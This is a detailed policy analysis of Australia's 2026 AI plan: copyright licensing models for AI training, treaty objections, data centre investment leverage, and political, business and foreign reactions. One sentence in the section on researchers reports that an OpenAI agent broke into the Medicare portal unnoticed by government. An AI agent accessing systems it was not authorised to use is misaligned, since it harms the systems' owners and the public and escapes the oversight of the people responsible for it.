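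Only voluntary licensing clearly fits Albanese's promise that artists would control the use and price of their work. A statutory licence would give them control over neither. An extended collective licence could arguably fit if opting out were easy, because the novelist could opt out and then ask the developer for A$500. But authors who hadn't heard of the scheme would have no say in the price, and Albanese made the promise to all artists.

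The central fund has the same problem, and nothing ties the writer's share to what her book is worth to a developer. The quota is furthest from the promise on price, because a developer pays nothing for her work unless she has protected it.

UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) put forward another framework on 28 October, presenting it as a way to help creators without trying to reverse AI development. To meet the July pledge, this framework, like the government's models, must let the novelist refuse and set her own price.

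### The cost of asking millions of owners

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that negotiating with creators one by one would be impractical because a good model needs an enormous number of works, many owners can only be reached individually, and reaching them often costs more than the licence is worth.

Negotiation costs can prevent a licensing deal even when both sides would accept the price. Say a novelist would accept A$50 for a licence that is worth A$50 to the developer. If negotiating takes two hours of staff time at A$60 an hour, the deal won't happen because the developer would have to spend A$120 on top of the price.

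Rod Sims, a former chair of Australia's competition regulator, disagrees. He led the work on the News Media Bargaining Code, which Australasian Lawyer credits with making Google and Meta pay Australian media companies A$1 billion. In a November speech to country newspaper publishers, he said AI companies would need to deal with far fewer suppliers than the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths do.

Sims is probably right about large catalogues, but his comparison works less well for the open web. Supermarkets don't deal with millions of tiny suppliers, but an AI developer licensing the open web would have to, because millions of people each own the copyright in a few blog posts or holiday photographs.

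But the comparison also weakens the premise that a model needs so many works. A supermarket that can't agree with one apple grower buys from another, and a developer could likewise leave out the Hobart novel and have a model that is hardly any worse. Leaving out most Australian writing would do more damage, which is a reason to pay for large catalogues but doesn't show that the developer needs every book.

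High negotiating costs therefore support collective licensing, but they don't alone justify taking away an author's right to refuse. Extending the licence to non-members' works is easiest to defend where the owners are hard to find and each work is worth very little.

Sims wants the government to make AI companies negotiate commercial agreements, or leave disputes to the courts. A lawsuit would cost the novelist far more than A$500, so the courts would mostly help big companies. The threat of arbitration under the bargaining code got Google and Meta to negotiate, so a similar code for AI might help. It could let an author or her collecting society call for an arbitrator when a developer refused to make a serious offer. She would keep her control as long as the developer couldn't start arbitration without her consent.

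### Does a licensing market already work?

Creators' groups say the government has no reason to intervene because companies are already buying licences. IT Brief Australia listed several agreements:

- Google with the Australian news agency AAP
- OpenAI with The Guardian and News Corp
- the music-making service Udio with Merlin, which represents independent record labels
- the Australian design company Canva with Getty Images
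- the record companies Warner, Universal and Sony with various AI platforms.

These deals show that AI companies can find copyright owners and agree on a price, at least when the owners are large. They are weaker evidence that companies will pay for training, because some of the deals cover other uses. OpenAI's agreement with The Guardian, for instance, lets ChatGPT show summaries of the newspaper's reporting with credit. A developer might pay to show current news but refuse to pay to train on an old novel.

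Annabelle Herd of the recording industry association ARIA thinks music offers a model for other creative industries. At a creators' rally at Parliament House on 1 July, she said the music industry already had a sophisticated system for licensing music online and wanted to repeat it with AI companies, according to ArtistDirect's *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms* (2026). Universal's Jonathan Dworkin similarly said the industry beat piracy because streaming services built a better product. Music is only partly an example of voluntary licensing, because the services negotiated with record companies for the recordings but have a compulsory licence under American law for the underlying songs. A handful of companies could also license most of the recordings that listeners wanted, an advantage that book licensing lacks.

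Creators' complaints also suggest that the market isn't working in Australia. APRA AMCOS, still waiting for a major AI platform to request a licence, accused OpenAI in September of having "no intention to pay". Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors said in July that technology companies were offering "chump change". The law may need to fix a market with few buyers and very low offers.

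The creators can answer that the prospect of reform is keeping buyers away. A developer has little reason to pay for Australian licences this year if Parliament may let it copy the same works more cheaply next year. If so, every month of consultation delays the market that would show whether reform is necessary. A firm decision to keep the permission rule would test the claim.

The Productivity Commission first suggested an exception but later reached a similar conclusion. Its final report in December 2025 called changes to copyright law "premature", according to York Park Group's *Copyright was built for humans. AI has changed the context*, and recommended watching the relationship between AI companies and copyright owners for three years. Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an international alliance that wrote to Albanese on 2 November, cited this advice to support its position. It also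 quoted the Indian technology industry group Nasscom, which warned that a new law could displace commercial deals that were "quietly working".

The Commission's advice fits the evidence better than the claim that the market has failed or that it already works, because most of the deals are recent and few buyers have tried to license Australian catalogues for training. The drawback is that three years is a long time for a company choosing where to train its next model.

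### The treaty argument

News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories told Albanese in a letter that the reported proposals would clearly violate Australia's treaties. They named the Berne Convention (the main international copyright treaty), the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, the WIPO Copyright Treaty and the free trade agreement with the United States. They mentioned the "three-step test" but did not apply it to the proposals.

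Under that test, a country may limit authors' exclusive rights only if the limit satisfies all three conditions:

1. It applies to certain special cases.
2. It doesn't conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, meaning the ways in which owners usually earn money from it or could reasonably expect to.
3. It doesn't unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

A statutory licence for all commercial AI training could fail the first condition because it would cover nearly every published work and any developer. The second condition is a bigger obstacle. If owners can sell training licences, a law that lets developers train on their works without permission conflicts with a normal way of earning money, and each new deal strengthens this argument. A fair fee helps with the third condition, but the licence must still meet the other two.

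The best reply is that treaties have never given authors an absolute veto. Australia's statutory licence for schools has existed for decades alongside the Berne Convention. In 2019 the EU passed a law that lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owners opt out, and no country has won a World Trade Organization case against it. However, schools copy works for teaching, whereas an AI company may build a product that competes with the authors it copied. The lack of a successful challenge to the EU law also does not amount to a ruling that the law is valid.

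The treaty objection is strongest against the quota option, which lets a developer copy works commercially without paying most of their owners. It is weakest against an extended collective licence with payment and an easy opt-out.

The opt-out may also conflict with the Berne Convention, under which authors' rights must not depend on formalities such as registering a book. A rule that the Hobart novelist must "digitally protect" her book to keep control over its use in AI training looks a lot like a formality. The government could answer that she would keep her copyright against everybody else without doing anything, and that the EU's opt-out works in a similar way. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough.

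The Digital Creators Coalition argued that if developers could copy American books but only Australians could claim from the fund, the scheme would break Australia's promise to treat American copyright owners as well as its own. This is the coalition's strongest treaty argument. The government could address it by paying foreign authors too, but each creator would then receive much less. A fund of A$100 million would pay 20,000 Australian creators A$5,000 each, but only A$50 each if two million creators around the world shared it.

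Even a clear breach might not help the novelist, because she can't sue the Australian government for breaking a treaty. Another country would have to complain. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel used the three-step test to rule against an American law that let most bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. The United States paid some compensation and kept the law.

Sims warned that overseas owners could challenge the proposals under the Australian Constitution, which requires federal laws that acquire property to do so "on just terms". Copyright is property, but the High Court distinguishes between acquiring it and reducing the owner's rights. In 1993 the Court said that letting people tape music at home didn't acquire the copyright owners' property. A court might view an AI licence differently, because it would give particular companies a valuable commercial benefit.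 A fair fee would largely answer the objection, so the quota option is again the riskiest.

In the 1993 case, the High Court struck down a levy on blank tapes that was meant to compensate musicians for home taping. The levy was a tax, and Parliament had passed it in the wrong kind of Act. Payments into a central AI fund might avoid that result if they were the price of a licence. Otherwise, Parliament might have to pass them as a separate tax.

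### Would artists get more if companies trained in Australia?

Supporters of reform argue that creators get nothing when companies train abroad, but would get at least something from a scheme that persuaded those companies to train in Australia.

The claim that creators get nothing is too broad, because News Corp and The Guardian have both signed deals with OpenAI, though it is much closer to the truth for the Hobart novelist.

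A harder problem is that the scheme would have to stay cheap to attract developers. Suppose a developer would save A$30 million, before copyright fees, by training in Queensland instead of Texas, where it pays no such fees. It would pay Australian creators at most A$30 million, because above that Texas would be cheaper. If it trains on five million works, that comes to A$6 a work. If the government required A$50 a work, the developer would owe A$250 million and would choose Texas. Creators could be paid more if Queensland offered larger advantages, or if American courts made developers pay to train on copyrighted works.

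*Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported before the July speech that the Labor Party was split over a copyright exemption. Companies have openly linked their investments to copyright. In September, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training in Australia if it can't get past the "copyright barriers", according to Information Age, citing *The Australian*. Dean Ormston of APRA AMCOS answered, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price," and said his organisation wanted training to happen in Australia under licence.

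Ormston's offer is a fair test for music. If OpenAI named the songs it wanted and the two sides couldn't agree after serious talks, the case for reform would be stronger. But APRA AMCOS can't license novels, so a deal with it would solve only part of the problem.

The Digital Creators Coalition warned that a weaker law could hurt the AI industry, because other countries might shut out models trained under it. This is speculative. The EU expects developers to respect owners' opt-outs, and a developer could do that while training in Australia. The risk would be greater if courts in Europe or the United States ruled that a model trained without permission was itself an infringing copy.

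AI companies might not welcome a statutory licence either, because it would impose a compulsory fee on developers who hope to train without paying. According to the coalition's letter, India considered such a licence for AI training but did not go ahead with it after the US government, creators and the technology industry opposed it.

### The campaign and the inquiry's findings

Creators continued to object after the September disclosure. APRA AMCOS launched a campaign called "Not theirs to take" with support from authors, ARIA and The Guardian, and asked people to sign a petition and write to their local member. Some artists in Albanese's Sydney electorate also objected. EconoTimes reported that one, the designer Lu Campbell-Smith, called the opt-out requirement "outrageous". About 10% of workers in the electorate have cultural or creative jobs, compared with 4.2% nationally.

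ARIA also published a poll in which 78% of 1,524 adults wanted to keep the rule that AI companies need permission, and 9% wanted to change it (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*). Support for the rule was at least 65% in every age, gender, income and education group. This is strong evidence that the rule is popular, even allowing for who paid for the poll. It is weaker evidence of support for or opposition to a scheme that would pay creators and let them opt out, because the choice it reported was between keeping the permission rule and removing it.

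The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence tabled its final report on 24 November. The committee asked the government to make it easier for creators to get paid, and it wanted strong penalties for companies that didn't comply. As Bansal pointed out, it didn't explain how the payments would work, and it wanted to strengthen copyright while keeping Australia attractive to AI investors.

The two sides of the debate emphasised different parts of the report. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) emphasised the backing for a new way to compensate artists, and said the music industry still opposed any change. APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) welcomed the finding that creators must keep control of their work. Both readings are possible because the recommendation on payment doesn't settle whether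 an author can refuse. The government could implement the recommendation through an extended collective licence or a statutory one, or by helping small creators negotiate under the current law.

The Coalition's support is therefore less useful to the government than the headline suggests. Labor and the Coalition together could pass any of these models through the Senate without the Greens or Pocock. But Cash had said in September that the government should enforce existing copyright law and make AI companies negotiate with all rights holders. Coalition members can support a new way to pay artists and still vote against an opt-out.

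By early December the government had not chosen a model and, according to Bansal, was still consulting.

The committee also recommended that AI companies be more open about their training data, which would help under every licensing model that pays individual creators. A collecting society can't divide A$10 million fairly if it doesn't know which 200,000 books the developer used. Under the current law, the Hobart novelist could use a list of those books to check whether the developer had copied hers without permission.

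## Reactions to the plan as a whole, and whether Australia has the leverage it claims

Albanese's plan assumes that AI companies want to build in Australia enough to accept conditions they could avoid by building elsewhere. In his July speech, Albanese argued for this in roughly five steps:

1. AI companies need land, energy and computing power.
2. Australia has what they are looking for.
3. They will accept Australia's terms to get it.
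4. The government has to set those terms before they build.
5. If it acts now, Australians will get secure jobs, a stronger economy and less dependence on foreign technology.

Nobody seriously disputes that companies need land and power. They therefore have to accept some country's terms, but not necessarily Australia's.

### What Australia has to offer

Albanese's list of Australia's attractions included skilled graduates, critical minerals, space, sunlight, ties with Asia, a trusted legal system and a stable democracy. Canada could claim most of the same things, and sunlight is of little use to a data centre without solar farms and power lines. Kim and Brown added distance from wars in Europe and the Middle East to the list, but noted that Australia lacks the processing and manufacturing needed to turn its minerals into chips.

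Companies are investing, though. *Global AI leaders bet on Australia's success*, published by Austrade, the federal trade and investment agency, lists several large commitments. Microsoft plans to spend A$25 billion by 2029. OpenAI is a main customer of a planned campus in western Sydney, whose first phase should open in late 2027. The data centre company IREN plans an 800 MW campus in South Australia. Austrade's job is to promote investment, and its list covers everything since the National AI Plan of December 2025, so it can't show whether the July speech attracted or deterred investors.

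Forecasts of total investment vary widely. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation expects A$85 billion to A$135 billion within the next decade, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australia data centres to become ‘net-generators’ under proposed reforms*. Economists cited by the Chinese financial journalist 李, in *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力*, thought it could reach A$150 billion by 2030. Neither forecast shows how much investment would leave if the government set stricter terms.

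Opposition to data centres in the United States helps Australia. Charlton said in June that legislators in at least eleven states had introduced bills in 2026 to pause or ban new centres. Hours after Albanese's speech, New York's governor announced a one-year pause on new centres of 50 MW or more. *Anthropic 斥资150亿美元赴澳“圈地” 1.4GW 算力，AI基建军备赛逃离美国本土瓶颈* (赵) reported that the developer QTS abandoned an 850-hectare project in Virginia after residents objected and sued. Australian sites become more valuable as companies lose sites in the United States, unless Australian communities also turn against data centres, as the Tasmanian petitioners did.

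Companies most want power they can use soon, and Australia has little to spare. In Capital Brief's *‘Turning point’*, Belinda Dennett, who heads the industry group Data Centres Australia, said the 1.4 gigawatts Anthropic reportedly wanted was almost as much as the existing capacity of Australia's whole data centre industry. She cautioned that the investment might not go ahead, and said it would depend on firm energy supply, fast grid connections and planning approvals. In Energy-Storage.news' *Australia should treat data centres as ‘anchor tenants’ for clean energy infrastructure*, an executive at the operator AirTrunk argued that Australia must build generation, storage and transmission on an unprecedented scale even if it never approves another data centre.

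### Will companies accept the terms?

Anthropic is the best test so far of Australia's leverage. In April it agreed to align any future Australian operations with the Data Centre Expectations, according to w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment* (2026). After the July speech, a spokesman said the company took seriously its responsibility to meet the government's terms, according to de Silva, Shteyman and Ikonomou's *New rules for AI as critics lash 'energy vampires'*.

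The Queensland site that Anthropic leased in September is on farmland about 250 km west of Brisbane. According to the Reuters report that 李 relayed, the Singaporean developer, Zerra DC, will buy renewable power, pay for the grid connection without passing the cost to existing users, and cool the computers with a closed-loop air system that needs little water. Albanese had asked for much the same in July, but no federal law required it yet.

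The lease came three weeks after Queensland won its concession on coal and gas. If a developer was willing to buy renewable power in the state that had fought hardest against requiring it, the concession may have been unnecessary. The evidence is weak, because Reuters relied on two unnamed people and the developer could change its plans before it builds.

The low cost of the energy terms also suggests that companies will accept them. At A$40 million of chips per megawatt, a 100 MW data centre holds A$4 billion of chips. If they last five years, they cost A$800 million a year. Renewable certificates for all the centre's electricity would cost about A$17.5 million a year at A$20 each, roughly 2% of the yearly chip cost. Leaving the chips idle for a month while waiting for a grid connection would waste about A$67 million, almost as much as four years of certificates. At these prices, an owner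 would willingly buy the certificates to connect a month earlier.

This comparison leaves out firm supply, which could cost much more than certificates. It also applies only to conditions a company can pay to meet. A company might agree to pay for a wind farm but refuse to show an unreleased model to a foreign intelligence agency. OpenAI has said it isn't ready to discuss training in Australia while copyright barriers remain.

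Companies can set terms too. La Trobe professor Daswin De Silva told Scimex that the best AI labs were big American businesses with their government's full support, and that "they will dictate many of the terms locally". Senator David Pocock alleged that ministers were considering a copyright exemption in return for at least A$50 billion of data centre investment and about A$350 million a year for a creative fund. He called it "the ultimate dirty deal", according to The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*. The government rejected that description. If it was considering such a trade, it was bargaining with creators' rights as well as land and energy.

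### How easily companies could go elsewhere

Anthropic has other suppliers of computing. 赵 reported that it had recently signed a deal worth almost US$45 billion with SpaceX, about three times the value of its Australian tender, and was recruiting data centre staff in Japan as well as Australia. In August the Australian financial group Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC agreed to fund new data centres for Anthropic in the United States, so Australian money is helping to build sites that compete with Queensland. According to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic will pay rent and cover the local electricity bill.

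These alternatives matter most for AI training, which can happen almost anywhere. The people who described the Queensland lease to Reuters said the site would mainly be used for inference, or answering users' requests with a finished model. If they're right, the biggest deal since July will bring Australia little of the training it wanted.

Much inference could also move overseas. A signal can travel from Queensland to Singapore and back in roughly a tenth of a second, a delay that a customer waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice. Banks and government agencies that want to keep their data in Australia are harder to serve from overseas. Australia therefore has more leverage over computing for those customers than over the spare capacity a company uses to serve the rest of Asia.

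Competing locations impose conditions too. A company that leaves Australia to avoid a renewables requirement could easily face another in Ireland, which adopted an 80% renewables rule after effectively halting approvals of new data centres for several years. Campaigners are challenging Ireland's new policy in court because they fear it will lock in gas.

Albanese also warned that Australia would lose influence if it approached investors as "a disparate collection of states and councils and companies". Queensland and the Northern Territory broke ranks within a fortnight (PV Tech, *Queensland and the Northern Territory break ranks*).

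### Before and after construction

Albanese is right that the government must set terms for location and cooling before companies build, because both are hard to change later.

The government may be in a stronger position to impose taxes and annual charges after construction than before it. A company still choosing between Queensland and Texas can avoid a new charge by building in Texas, but once it has paid for a building in Queensland, it can't move it. Economists call this the "obsolescing bargain", and governments have often used it to demand more from foreign mines and oilfields once they were running. But the next investor will notice, and may demand a higher return or stay away.

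Data centres also differ from mines in that much of their value is in the chips, which a company can ship out. In Queensland, Anthropic is a tenant, and much of the money invested in the building will be Zerra DC's. If Australia passed a tougher law in 2030, Anthropic might let its lease expire and leave Zerra DC with the building. The government therefore has reason to settle any conditions that depend on Anthropic's cooperation, such as early access to its models, before the company moves in.

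The government can negotiate over that site without waiting for the 2027 law. In mid-September the lease still needed approval from Australia's foreign investment authorities. The Treasurer can attach conditions to such approvals, for example on security or the use of local suppliers, and a company that breaks them faces penalties. This power covers only foreign investors, though, so an Australian company building next door could avoid such conditions.

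Many projects may be too far along for the new terms to apply. The Australian Greens counted more than 90 data centres already in the pipeline and called for a moratorium until the standards were ready. Joe Rafalowicz of Greenpeace accused Albanese of "rolling out the red carpet" while leaving the industry unregulated until at least 2027. A moratorium would preserve the government's leverage over location but deny investors the speed they want in return. A less disruptive option would be to announce now that the duties will cover any centre that begins construction after a set date.

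### Who would benefit

Australia could get less than Albanese promised even from a company that accepts every condition. He said the country could be "much more than a data warehouse for AI products made overseas". Kim and Brown pointed out that almost all of Australia's data centre infrastructure hosts foreign-owned inference capacity, which adds little to the country's own ability to develop AI. Based on Reuters' description, the Queensland campus would add more of this capacity.

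Researchers raised this concern on the day of the speech. In the University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's 'AI in Australia's interest' address* (2026), the business academic Raffaele Fabio Ciriello compared the plan with Australia's gas industry, where he said foreign companies exported much of the value and left the public with the environmental and social harms. He wanted public and community ownership. Mike Seymour, another business academic, was more positive but noted that Albanese had not offered more money for research or universities.

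Albanese cited new government research showing that graduate employment was high and the number of technology jobs was growing. Fan Yang, a researcher at Melbourne Law School, replied through Scimex that the employment rate indicates little about the quality of those jobs or their connection with AI. The figures also predate the opening of any new training site, so they can't show what the plan will add.

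Stephen King of the Productivity Commission, who had warned in 2025 against economy-wide AI rules, wrote that Australia did not need an "expensive, duplicative Aussie-AI model" and could instead build on its strength in exporting business software. For example, a Brisbane company that sells AI tools to hospitals could run them on a model trained anywhere. If most of the money is in selling software like this, a local training site matters less to the economy than Albanese suggested, though it could still help with security and influence.

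### The comparison with the social media ban

Albanese cited Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 as evidence that the country can set an example. He announced the ban in September 2024, and it began in December 2025. He said critics had told the government it was too late to act and the platforms were too powerful. By his count, more than 20 countries have since introduced similar age limits or are introducing them.

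If the count is right, it shows that a middle-sized country can put an idea on other governments' agendas, but not that the ban protects children or that those governments acted because Australia did. Eduardo Velloso, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, noted that Albanese had described the ban as a way of sending a signal, and said its problems were "in how it was actually implemented". He expected the AI plan to face the same difficulty.

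The comparison also fails because the two policies apply to different things. The ban restricts who can use a platform in Australia, so Instagram would still be covered if it moved its computers to Singapore, and could avoid the ban only by leaving the Australian market. The data centre plan asks companies to build in Australia and places duties on those buildings. A company can avoid all of those duties by building in another country, and still sell its chatbot to Australians.

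| | Under-16 social media ban | Data centre and training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| What the company wants | Australian users | Land, power and computing |
| How it could avoid the rule | Leave the Australian market | Build or train in another country |
| What Australia loses if it does | A service people use | Investment, jobs and influence |
| Effect if other countries copy the rule | Fewer children on the platforms worldwide | Fewer places to escape the conditions |

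Australia would benefit more from other countries copying its data centre rules than it did from them copying its social media age limit, which it could enforce alone. If Japan and Canada also required data centres to underwrite renewable power, a company would have less reason to leave Queensland. Without that requirement, those countries could advertise cheaper sites.

The frontier AI safety rules announced in November resemble the ban more closely if they apply to every developer that sells in Australia. The government would then rely on each company wanting to keep its Australian customers, as it does with Instagram.

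### Political reactions at home

Taylor, for the Coalition, complained of more bureaucracy and said the priority should be getting the best AI for cyber defence, according to FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026). His technology spokesman, Aaron Violi, thought the Office of AI was three years too late, while deputy Liberal leader Jane Hume warned that red tape would leave Australia behind. Braddish and Maher (2026), in *News and politics*, also quoted Violi criticising Labor's earlier plan for an AI Act as overregulation. The government could fairly reply that acting three years earlier would have meant passing the kind of law he opposed.

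Violi made a better point when he said ministers had conflated regulating AI with regulating data centres (Rintoul, *Australia's new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*). The consultation paper later confirmed that the standards would leave out most uses of AI. The Coalition doesn't oppose every restriction on AI companies. Before the speech, Taylor had broken with his party's hands-off approach and demanded copyright protection for creators (Olbrycht-Palmer, *Opposition leader Angus Taylor vows to 'get the balance right' on AI*).

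The Greens wanted more regulation. Senator David Shoebridge said the plan was Australia "being carved up to suit a handful of US tech billionaires", though he had then seen only excerpts of the speech. He also called for an independent regulator with statutory powers, and four months later the government promised one for frontier AI. After National Cabinet met in August, his colleague Sarah Hanson-Young accused Albanese of giving in to the fossil fuel and technology industries "at the first hurdle" (Australian Greens, *PM’s data centre backflip is a climate and energy disaster*, 2026). The independent MP Allegra Spender supported the plan but wished the government had acted earlier.

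Inside Labor, the best-known critic was Ed Husic, who had pushed for an AI Act as industry minister before losing his place in cabinet. An SBS News headline about the plan quoted his phrase "doomed to failure", which makes him sound more hostile to the plan than he was. FBC News' *'Getting this right'* (2026) reported that he had used the phrase the day before the speech, about giving big technology companies a social licence. He argued that self-regulation had failed for decades and that no company would limit its own products while its rivals did not. On the day of the speech, he welcomed the government's action but complained that it had responded faster to "dangerous strawberries" (a 2018 scare over needles hidden in fruit) than to high-risk AI. His criticism was therefore that the plan left too much out.

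Unions had already asked for some of what Albanese announced. In February they joined industry, community and environment groups in proposing eight principles for data centres, including that operators install their own renewable energy, train new tradespeople and use water responsibly (Medianet, *Data centre rush must power itself say industry, unions and environment groups*, 2026). Unions had less success on AI in the workplace. Employment Minister Amanda Rishworth ruled out giving them a veto over employers' use of AI, and the Labor conference settled for a task force on its risks and opportunities.

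Polls offer only indirect evidence of what the public thinks of the plan. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, which found Australians unusually sceptical of AI's benefits, was about AI in general and came before the speech. The recording industry's poll was about copyright. Both suggest that voters would welcome restrictions on AI companies, but neither measured whether voters would accept losing a data centre or paying more for power to get those restrictions.

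### Business and researchers

Business groups welcomed the plan while trying to limit what it would require. *Industry cautiously supportive of govt's new Office of AI* (Pollock, 2026) quotes Bran Black, head of the Business Council of Australia, as saying that the country was in a race and "can't be too prescriptive". He put the cost of regulation at A$160 billion a year, but that figure covers the whole economy and doesn't show what these rules would cost. In *AI opportunity significant, but detail will be critical* (2026), the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI) said it hoped the government would stop changing its approach to AI, a reasonable complaint given that the government proposed guardrails in 2024 and dropped them in 2025.

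Microsoft's regional president, Jane Livesey, strongly supported a single national framework. *Australia's tech leaders back Albanese's AI strategy* (Tarre, 2026) reports that some executives thought clearer rules could end the uncertainty that had slowed boardroom decisions. Their support fits Albanese's claim that good rules attract investment, but the framework had no thresholds or penalties in July, so it was easy to support. A company's response to a specific draft bill will be better evidence.

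King, speaking for the Productivity Commission, supported the plan but warned that the standards should be "targeted and proportionate". He worried that governments would keep adding nonessential conditions until investors gave up. This is a real risk for a bill that already covers energy, water, jobs, training, research and the arts. Each condition may cost little, but a developer has to meet all of them before opening.

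Several researchers had the opposite concern, that the plan promised more than it would deliver. Johanna Weaver of the Tech Policy Design Institute said hard decisions on copyright, workers and the environment had to follow quickly. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall was pleased that the government had abandoned an almost "wait and see" approach, but found little detail on what the standards meant. Lizzie O'Shea, chair of Digital Rights Watch, wanted no closed-door deals with technology companies. Two months later, Pocock's leaked slides showed that the government was consulting confidentially on copyright. In *Australia's AI complacency* (2026), the defence analyst Michael Shoebridge (not the Greens senator of the same surname) dismissed the speech as offering "faster horses for the age of aircraft".

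AI safety researchers worried more about what models could do. The legal academic Brendan Walker-Munro warned that using AI to design a biological weapon might not be illegal in Australia. Rebecca Johnson, who supported the new office, said the country was "nowhere near ready" for AI agents that plan and act for themselves. By then, OpenAI's agent had already broken into the Medicare portal, but nobody in the Australian government knew. The November safeguards address the concern about what models could do much more directly than anything Albanese announced in July.

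### Reactions abroad

Much of the foreign coverage reported the announcement without assessing it. The Citizen in South Africa (*Australia to create Office of AI*, 2026) and The Express Tribune in Pakistan (*'We should not treat AI as a threat,' Australian premier rolls out*, 2026) ran news agency reports. China Daily's *Australia rolls out AI road map to boost governance* (2026) presented the plan as a way to develop the industry and strengthen its governance.

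China's *Global Times* focused more on the conflict with American companies. Its article *澳大利亚政府成立AI办公室* (白, 2026) cited earlier reports that Anthropic was unwilling to negotiate and pay for Australian music and books under existing law. According to more cautious Australian coverage, the company wanted clarity on copyright but had reportedly not asked for an exemption.

These press reports don't establish any foreign government's position. The American ambassador's criticism was about the digital duty of care, so it doesn't show what the US government thinks of the data centre rules. Albanese promised to consult Australia's trading partners on the framework, which gives the US government a chance to object before Parliament votes.

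The US government would have some grounds to complain that the plan discriminates against American companies. Most of the companies that might train frontier models in Australia are American, so conditions on training would mainly affect them even if the law never mentioned nationality. The energy and water duties are easier to defend as equal treatment, because they would also apply to Australian operators such as NEXTDC. A trade complaint over licensing fees would also be awkward for the US government, since American authors and record companies want those fees.

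The US government can also restrict access to the advanced American models that Australian businesses and security agencies depend on. If Australia made access to unreleased models a condition of training, an American company might need its own government's permission to comply. King wanted Australia to negotiate supply agreements with other "middle powers", and Kim and Brown proposed that it build an open source model with Britain and Canada. Either would take years, so Australia will probably have to negotiate its first training conditions while it still depends on American models.
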